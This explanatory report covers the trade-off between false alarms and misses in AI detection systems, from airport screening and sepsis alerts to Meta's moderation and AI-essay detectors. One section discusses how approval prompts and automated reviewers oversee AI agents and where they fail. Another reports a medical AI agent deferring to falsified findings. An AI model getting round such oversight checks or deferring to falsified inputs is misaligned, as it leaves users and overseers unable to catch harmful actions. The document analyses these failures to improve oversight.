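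Another error, called a miscue, occurs when the system frames the wrong place in a bag that has a weapon elsewhere. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested the effect of miscues on professional screeners and included 99 of them in the analysis. The system detected 75% of bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms to each of three groups. One group got them all on harmless bags, another got them all on bags with a gun or a knife, and the third got half of each.

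Knife detection was roughly eight percentage points lower among screeners who had miscues. The differences were smaller for guns, which are easier to see. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may make screeners stop searching the rest of the image, as a misplaced box might on a mammogram.

Trust ratings averaged about 3 out of 7 in all three groups, with no significant difference. The researchers think screeners based their trust on how well the system detected bombs, so a manager who surveyed their trust would not have learned about the missed knives. Every group's system gave wrong alarms, so the experiment can't show whether wrong alarms lower trust in general.

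Screeners did not rely too much on the absence of an alarm. They found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, so they must have caught at least nine of the 16 that the system missed. They also had to search every image for guns and knives, so they had no reason to skip a bag when the system raised no alarm.

CASRA (2025) advises screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. This would require few resources, but screeners may find it hard to do if they don't notice that the frame is affecting their search. Huegli and colleagues go further and recommend a second search of every bag with an alarm.

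Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) report in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* that factual knowledge about the AI can raise trust among screeners with a high affinity for technology and lower it among those with a low affinity.

### Alerts that a patient is getting worse

Some hospitals use software that monitors vital signs and test results for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The positive predictive value (PPV) and response rate of these alerts are easy to misread because staff are already looking after the patients.

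Suppose the software monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. It gives alerts for 40 of them and for 160 other patients, so its PPV is 20%. But staff have already begun to treat 25 of the 40, so only 15 of the 200 alerts, or 7.5%, lead to a useful change in treatment. If staff act on only those 15, their low response rate looks like a severe cry-wolf effect, even though they neglected nobody. Air traffic controllers' response rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

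To see whether compliance has changed, a hospital needs to record when treatment started and compare how staff responded over time to true alerts that came before treatment.

Staff will discover some of the ten misses during ordinary care, but they are less likely to discover a missed tumour that way. Treatment can also make a true alert look false. If antibiotics stop an infection early, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the records will show a false alarm.

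### Guns on school cameras

Two incidents in the United States in 2025 show how differently people discover misses and false alarms. In Nashville, gun-detection software missed the gun that a student used in a fatal school shooting. In Baltimore County, software flagged a student's snack bag as a gun, and police handcuffed him.

The false alarm was obvious as soon as police looked at the bag, but the miss became known only because somebody fired the gun.

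The two incidents are also reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, although no threshold can help when the camera has no clear view of the gun.

Because guns in schools are so rare, most gun alerts there could be false. Responding to a false alert can be dangerous if it brings armed police to a child, so the best policy is often to have a trained person quickly check the image before police confront anyone. The check delays the response to a real gun by a few seconds, so someone has to be available to do it immediately.

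### AI agents that ask for permission

AI agents can edit files, run commands and send messages on a user's behalf. Many ask for permission before certain actions. These requests work like alerts about possibly harmful actions, so a user who approves one without reading it is ignoring an alert. The developer sets the alert threshold by choosing which actions require permission.

A high approval rate can mean either that users have grown tired of the requests or that most requests are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who reads them all and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 98%. A user who refuses a random 2% without reading any will also approve 98%, but will probably stop none of the harmful actions. A user who approves everything will have a rate only two percentage points higher.

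Developers could include harmless imitations of dangerous requests, which users ought to refuse, and measure how often users approve them. If these approvals rise over a long session while users spend less time reading the requests, fatigue is the likely cause. If users refuse nearly all of the test requests, a high approval rate for other requests is probably harmless.

Another option is an automated reviewer that approves actions it judges safe and refers only suspicious ones to the user. Suppose it refers 1% of harmless actions and lets through 10% of harmful ones. If 2% of all actions are harmful, about 65% of those it refers will be harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, that share falls to about 8%, and users may start to approve the referred actions automatically as well.

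When an automated reviewer allows a harmful action, the user gets no approval request and may not notice until there is damage. Replacing frequent approval requests with an automated reviewer therefore reduces interruptions but makes the user rely much more on the absence of a request as a sign that an action is safe.

An AI reviewer might also give too much weight to another system's output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* presented false findings to a medical AI agent that had already given its own assessment. The supposed source of the advice affected the result, unlike in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with people, but this test separated the sources less cleanly.

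### How to audit silent cases

Checking every case is the most complete way to count misses. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* compared AI results with the study's own classification for all 990 scans. The AI missed lesions in 23 cases that needed attention and put another six in too low a risk category, giving a false-negative rate of 14%. It correctly cleared 489 scans. Based on these figures, about 21% of cases needed attention and about 38% of the AI's positive results were correct.

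When the researchers reclassified the 29 discrepant cases by criteria from 2025, all of them counted as negative. Auditors therefore need to define a miss clearly before they start and keep to that definition. Participants in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* marked the AI down heavily for missing people in danger, although they knew it couldn't judge danger.

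Where there are too many cases to check, an auditor can sample more heavily from silent cases that came close to causing an alert. At the higher threshold in the 10,000-case example, 15 of the 20 misses are among the 730 silent cases with scores just below it, and the other five are among 9,037 cases with lower scores. The auditor could check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, or about 1,270 cases. Each group's total is then

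estimated misses = misses found × (cases in the group ÷ cases checked)

On average, this audit finds eight misses, while a purely random sample of the same size finds between two and three. Its estimate of the total is typically off by about eight, compared with about 12 for the random sample. Auditors should not drop the low-scoring group to save time, because it contains the misses that the AI was most confident about.

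Another way to estimate how many events the system missed is to have a person look for them without seeing its results. Suppose the system finds 80 events, the person finds 70, and 56 are on both lists. The person found 70% of the system's events (56 ÷ 80). If they also found 70% of all events, the total is 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100, and the system missed 20.

This calculation works only if the person and the system miss different cases. If both tend to find the obvious events, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With 68 events on both lists, the estimate would be only about 82. This is a risk in imaging, since all three chest X-ray products detected fewer lesions as they became harder to see.

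Planted cases can show whether people notice when the AI fails. Airports already insert images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) planted eight false positives and four false negatives among the AI results for 90 chest X-rays. A hospital could do something similar with old scans, as long as no patient's treatment depended on the answer. But planted cases test only the kinds of error that someone thought to include, so they can't replace a sample of real cases where the AI raised no alert.

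Some misses are discovered only later, for example when a patient develops symptoms. Auditors can find some of these by matching later diagnoses to earlier scans, even if the patient has changed hospitals, as long as the hospitals share records. For every miss, they should record whether a person caught it at the time. If the AI's miss rate stays the same but staff catch fewer of its misses, they have probably started to rely on it more.

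## AI content flagging

Software that flags content may look for posts that break a platform's rules, essays written by AI, or messages from pupils who might be in danger. Because it flags something a person has written, a false alarm affects the writer as well as the moderator or teacher who reviews the flag. A miss usually affects someone else, such as the target of a threat that stays online.

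| | Error they see | Error they rarely see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person whose content the software flags | False alarms about their own content | Misses | Appeal, or write differently next time |
| Moderator or teacher | False alarms among the flags they review | Misses | Act on the flag, dismiss it or investigate |
| Person harmed by missed content | Misses that affect them | False alarms | Report the content |

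Users can reasonably disagree about the same flagging system. A user whose only flag was wrong won't be impressed that 90% of flags are correct, and someone who has received threats for weeks may think the platform removes almost nothing.

### Do compliance and reliance still apply?

A moderator complies with a flag by removing the post, and relies on the software by not checking unflagged posts. But moderators usually have little choice about reliance, because they work through a queue of flagged posts and the company decides whether anyone checks the rest.

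Some companies also use AI to shorten review queues. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes large language models that take posts out of the queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but if a model wrongly clears a post, no reviewer sees it.

Flagged users usually know what they meant or who wrote the essay, so instead of complying with the alert or relying on the system, they judge whether it treated them fairly and whether anyone will correct the mistake. An appeal works like a cross-check, except that the person requesting it has a stake in the result.

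Successful appeals are a poor measure of false alarms. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 100 users appeal and reviewers restore 16 posts, the error rate estimated from successful appeals is 1.6%, but the true rate is 10%. Making appeals harder would make the system look even more accurate.

Meta acknowledges in *Precision* (2025) that wrongful removals can damage people's trust in its platforms, but a survey of all users could easily fail to detect this. If 1% of users have a post wrongly removed and their trust falls by 5 points on a 10-point scale, the average across all users falls by only 0.05 points. To compare wrongful removals with missed abuse, an experimenter could randomly assign people on a mock platform to have a harmless post removed, to receive abuse that the filter missed, or to experience neither. The experimenter could then measure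 whether they keep posting and reporting abuse, as well as how much they say they trust the platform.

### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much more confidence before its filters removed content. He called this "a trade-off" because the filters would also catch less (Truth on the Market, 2025). Meta also decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations, while its software kept looking for illegal and high-severity content. The targets of less severe abuse therefore had to detect more of it themselves.

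Meta's later reports give figures for both false alarms and misses. "Precision" is the share of removals that were correct (the PPV), and "prevalence" is the estimated share of views that were of violating content. The table shows prevalence for violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category with the largest change.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | Possibly 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
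| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief rise | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Prevalence in this category roughly tripled, but the higher threshold can't be the whole reason. Meta attributed the increase in early 2025 partly to its work to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more violating content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a later increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adjustments to detection technology then lowered prevalence, and a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the most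 recent increase to real-world events. Most other categories changed little.

Mistaken removals can also fall because a company removes less. If removals drop from 1,000 to 500 and mistaken ones from 150 to 75, Meta can say it has halved its mistakes, although 15% of removals are still wrong. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals in some categories fell by as much as 50%.

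Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. If 10% to 20% of removals were wrong in late 2024 and about 10% were wrong a year later, the error rate at most halved, so the number of removals would also have to fall by at least half to produce that drop. This estimate is rough because the 75% covers only the United States and the later error rate is global.

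Meta's choice of denominator also affects how serious the mistakes seem. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten removals was wrong, but that fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were wrongly removed. The first figure matters more to a moderator deciding whether to believe a flag. Even the lower rate can mean many wrongful removals, because Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter. At one in 2,000 posts, there would be at least 100 million.

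### What outsiders can check

All these figures come from Meta, whose staff label the samples by its own rules. The precision figures don't yet cover every kind of enforcement. If a company relaxes its rules, content that used to count as a miss no longer does, even though it is just as unpleasant for its target. Yaël Eisenstat of Cybersecurity for Democracy argues in NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* that outsiders can't know how much dangerous content platforms act on unless something makes the platforms more transparent.

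The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's changes. The group found that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled.

This looks very different from Meta's own estimate for bullying and harassment on Facebook, which rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025. Both could be right, because members of Congress receive such a tiny share of Facebook's comments that abuse of them could multiply without changing the platform-wide average much.

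The study can't show how much of the increase the threshold caused. Meta changed its policies as well as its filters, and a new president took office the same month, which may have made political arguments angrier. The study could count only comments that stayed online, so it can't show whether people posted more threats or Meta removed fewer. AI models classified the comments, and manual checks found the classifications about 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Steady classification errors would not by themselves produce a fourfold increase, but the exact counts are uncertain.

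In October 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for suppressing political speech and for leaving up content that undermined elections, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). That month, Meta apologised after automated systems reacted to unusually frequent activity and took down an account belonging to the protest movement "No Kings". In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video containing hate speech against refugees.

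Changing a spam filter's threshold can't fix both false alarms and misses. Heavy activity may be a sign of spam, but a popular protest produces it too, so the filter needs better evidence to tell spam from protest.

Meta's tests suggest that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If that is true, Meta has improved sensitivity rather than just moved the threshold for flagging content. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports employees' complaints that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

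The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). This is a sixfold increase in the monthly rate, but some of it could be because more people knew where to report a takedown. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong.

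### How a cap on false accusations sets the threshold

Schools and universities use software to detect essays written by AI. A false accusation can seriously harm a student, so a university may set a limit on false accusations before it considers how many AI-written essays the software misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025) call this limit a policy cap in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*.

To cap false alarms at 1%, the university runs the detector on texts known to be human-written, then sets the threshold at a score that no more than 1% of them reach. The university chooses its false-alarm rate this way, but its miss rate depends on how good the detector is.

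Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays are written by AI. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 85%, the software flags 9 human-written essays and 85 AI-written ones. About one flag in ten is wrong, and the software misses 15 AI-written essays. If only 20 essays were AI-written, the software would still flag about 10 human-written essays but only 17 AI-written ones. A cap on the false-positive rate therefore doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong.

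A stricter cap of 0.1% would reduce the 9 false accusations to about 1. If it also reduced detection from 85% to 60%, the software would miss 25 more AI-written essays. The stricter cap would then be better if a false accusation is more than about three times as bad as a miss, and many teachers would probably agree that it is.

Jabarian and Imas measured this trade-off for four detectors, using 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four AI models. For one detector, Originality.ai, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced false positives from 0.27% to 0.11% but increased misses of text by Claude Opus 4 from 30% to 35%. Raising it again to 0.9 increased misses to 42% without further reducing false positives in this sample.

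Another detector, Pangram, did much better. Even under the strictest false-positive cap, 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. However, a sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test a cap that strict. Even if none of them were false positives, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 0.15%, or about 1.4 false accusations per 900 honest essays.

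### When the essays differ from the test set

A cap on the false-positive rate holds only if the texts used to set it resemble the ones the detector will judge. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an open version of Pangram, set to give 1% false positives on benchmark text, had a false-positive rate of 4.5% on real English-only web pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. At those rates, 900 honest essays would lead to about 40 or 256 false accusations instead of 9. The method overstates the rates, according to the paper, and web pages aren't essays, but the increase is still a reason for each university to test detectors on its own students' older work.

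Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that false alarms can also vary by genre. It tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 16 fiction passages (10% of the fiction) and 3 others (1% of the rest).

All three detectors caught nearly all the AI text that came from a simple prompt. When an AI model imitated a particular author's style, they missed 10% to 18% of the text, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages. A student who puts some effort into cheating is therefore much more likely to escape detection.

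False positives may also fall repeatedly on the same students, because writing style persists from one essay to the next. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have an 18% chance of flagging an honest student at least once over 20 essays. Because style persists, it is more likely that most honest students are never flagged and a few are flagged several times. A teacher could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first, when the student's writing style caused both.

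### Which event is the detector looking for?

Many teachers allow students to polish their own writing with AI, so the event that matters to them is a student breaking the rules. For these teachers, a flag on permitted AI editing is a nuisance alarm, like a collision warning about a car that is turning off the road.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the 2013–2015 abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so lighter editing might produce fewer flags.

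Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent edited abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%. The detector was good at finding traces of AI in the wording, but those traces don't show who had the ideas.

Pangram also flagged 27% of the recent original abstracts in theology and 2% in chemistry. Theologians may have used AI more, or their vocabulary may resemble AI writing, since abstracts with longer and more academic words scored higher. Nobody knows how many of these authors used AI, so the difference doesn't prove there were false alarms.

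Karr and colleagues then put the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", software designed to help AI text evade detectors. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the humanized texts. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust to a different humanizer, so detection depends on which tools and versions students use. In the worst case, a detector will mostly catch students who use AI openly and miss those who hide it.

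Universities can also raise a detector's low false-positive rate by counting weaker results as evidence of AI use. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives its confidence in the label. An admissions officer who treats a "Mixed" label as evidence of cheating in effect lowers the threshold for flagging an essay. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that counting mixed labels and accepting lower confidence increased false positives about tenfold.

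A teacher also can't check a flag as easily as a moderator, who can read a post and see whether it contains a threat. Rereading an essay may not reveal who wrote it. Drafts, revision histories and a conversation about the work are better evidence. Without them, the teacher is much like the students in the plant simulation who couldn't inspect the containers, and is likely to accept nearly every flag or ignore most of them.

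### Pupils' messages and requests to AI assistants

Some schools use software that scans pupils' messages and documents for signs of self-harm or violence. As with sepsis alerts, an alert can be correct and still need no action. For example, it may concern a pupil who is in distress but already sees a counsellor. Other alerts may be false alarms, such as one triggered by an essay about a suicide in a novel.

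The harm from a false alarm depends on who responds. A counsellor who reads the message in context may need only a minute to dismiss the alarm, though the pupil has still lost some privacy. Sending police to the pupil does far more harm, as with the false gun alert in Baltimore County, so it requires much stronger evidence. Pupils may also respond to false alarms by moving to an app that the school can't monitor. The system would then miss more, but staff might notice only that there were fewer alerts.

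Developers of AI assistants have a more extreme base-rate problem when they filter requests for help with serious crimes. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. If a filter blocks 95 of these and 0.1% of the harmless requests, it will block about 10,000 harmless requests, which is more than 99% of everything it blocks.

The filter is still worthwhile if helping with a dangerous request is more than about 105 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Helping with a weapon that could kill thousands of people clearly meets that threshold. But the calculation changes if a blocked user also loses their account, because a false alarm then does much more harm than a refused answer alone.

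### Matching the threshold to the action

Removing a post prevents more harm than labelling it, but does more damage if the post was harmless. The PPV rule from earlier sections also applies to such choices if *M* is the harm the action prevents, rather than all the harm the post could do. The numbers below are invented and assume that a harmful post does 10 units of harm if it stays up.

| Action | Net harm prevented if the post is harmful | Harm done if the post is harmless | Better than doing nothing when the probability of harm is above |
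|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 8.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Label | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Remove automatically | 10 | 30 | 75% |

The figures for review are based on three assumptions: reviewers always decide correctly, each review takes 0.5 units of time, and a harmful post does 1 unit of harm while it waits for review.

With enough reviewers, the platform should send posts to review when the probability of harm is between about 6% and 95%, and remove posts automatically only above that range. It should not use labels in this case, because review does more good at every probability where a label is better than doing nothing. Without reviewers, the platform should label posts when the probability of harm is between about 33% and 82%, and remove them above that range. Labels are therefore most useful for posts that reviewers have no time to read.

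A platform that cuts its human reviewers should not automatically remove all the posts they would have reviewed. In this example, the platform would label posts with a 50% chance of being harmful instead of reviewing them. Removing them would do more harm than leaving them alone.

A platform should also consider how reviewers will react before sending them every post above 6%. A mostly harmless queue may produce a cry-wolf effect, and reviewers can then no longer be assumed to always decide correctly. Sorting the queue by severity and probability would at least show them the posts most worth reading while they are paying attention.

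The digital rights group EFF (2025) encourages platforms to use tools other than removal against misinformation. Meta already varies its response by audience. It proactively hides some harmful content, including bullying, from teenagers, but waits for reports before acting on less severe violations elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to essays. Turnitin, which sells an AI detector to universities, told Times Higher Education that it tries to keep false positives below 1%, accepts missing some AI text in return, and intends a result to start a conversation between teacher and student (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026). In the class of 1,000, that would mean 94 conversations, 9 of them with honest students. A university that punished students on the score alone would punish those 9 too. Even a conversation can feel like an accusation, so teachers could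 ask every student to explain their work briefly, which could also help them find some of the 15 AI-written essays the detector missed.
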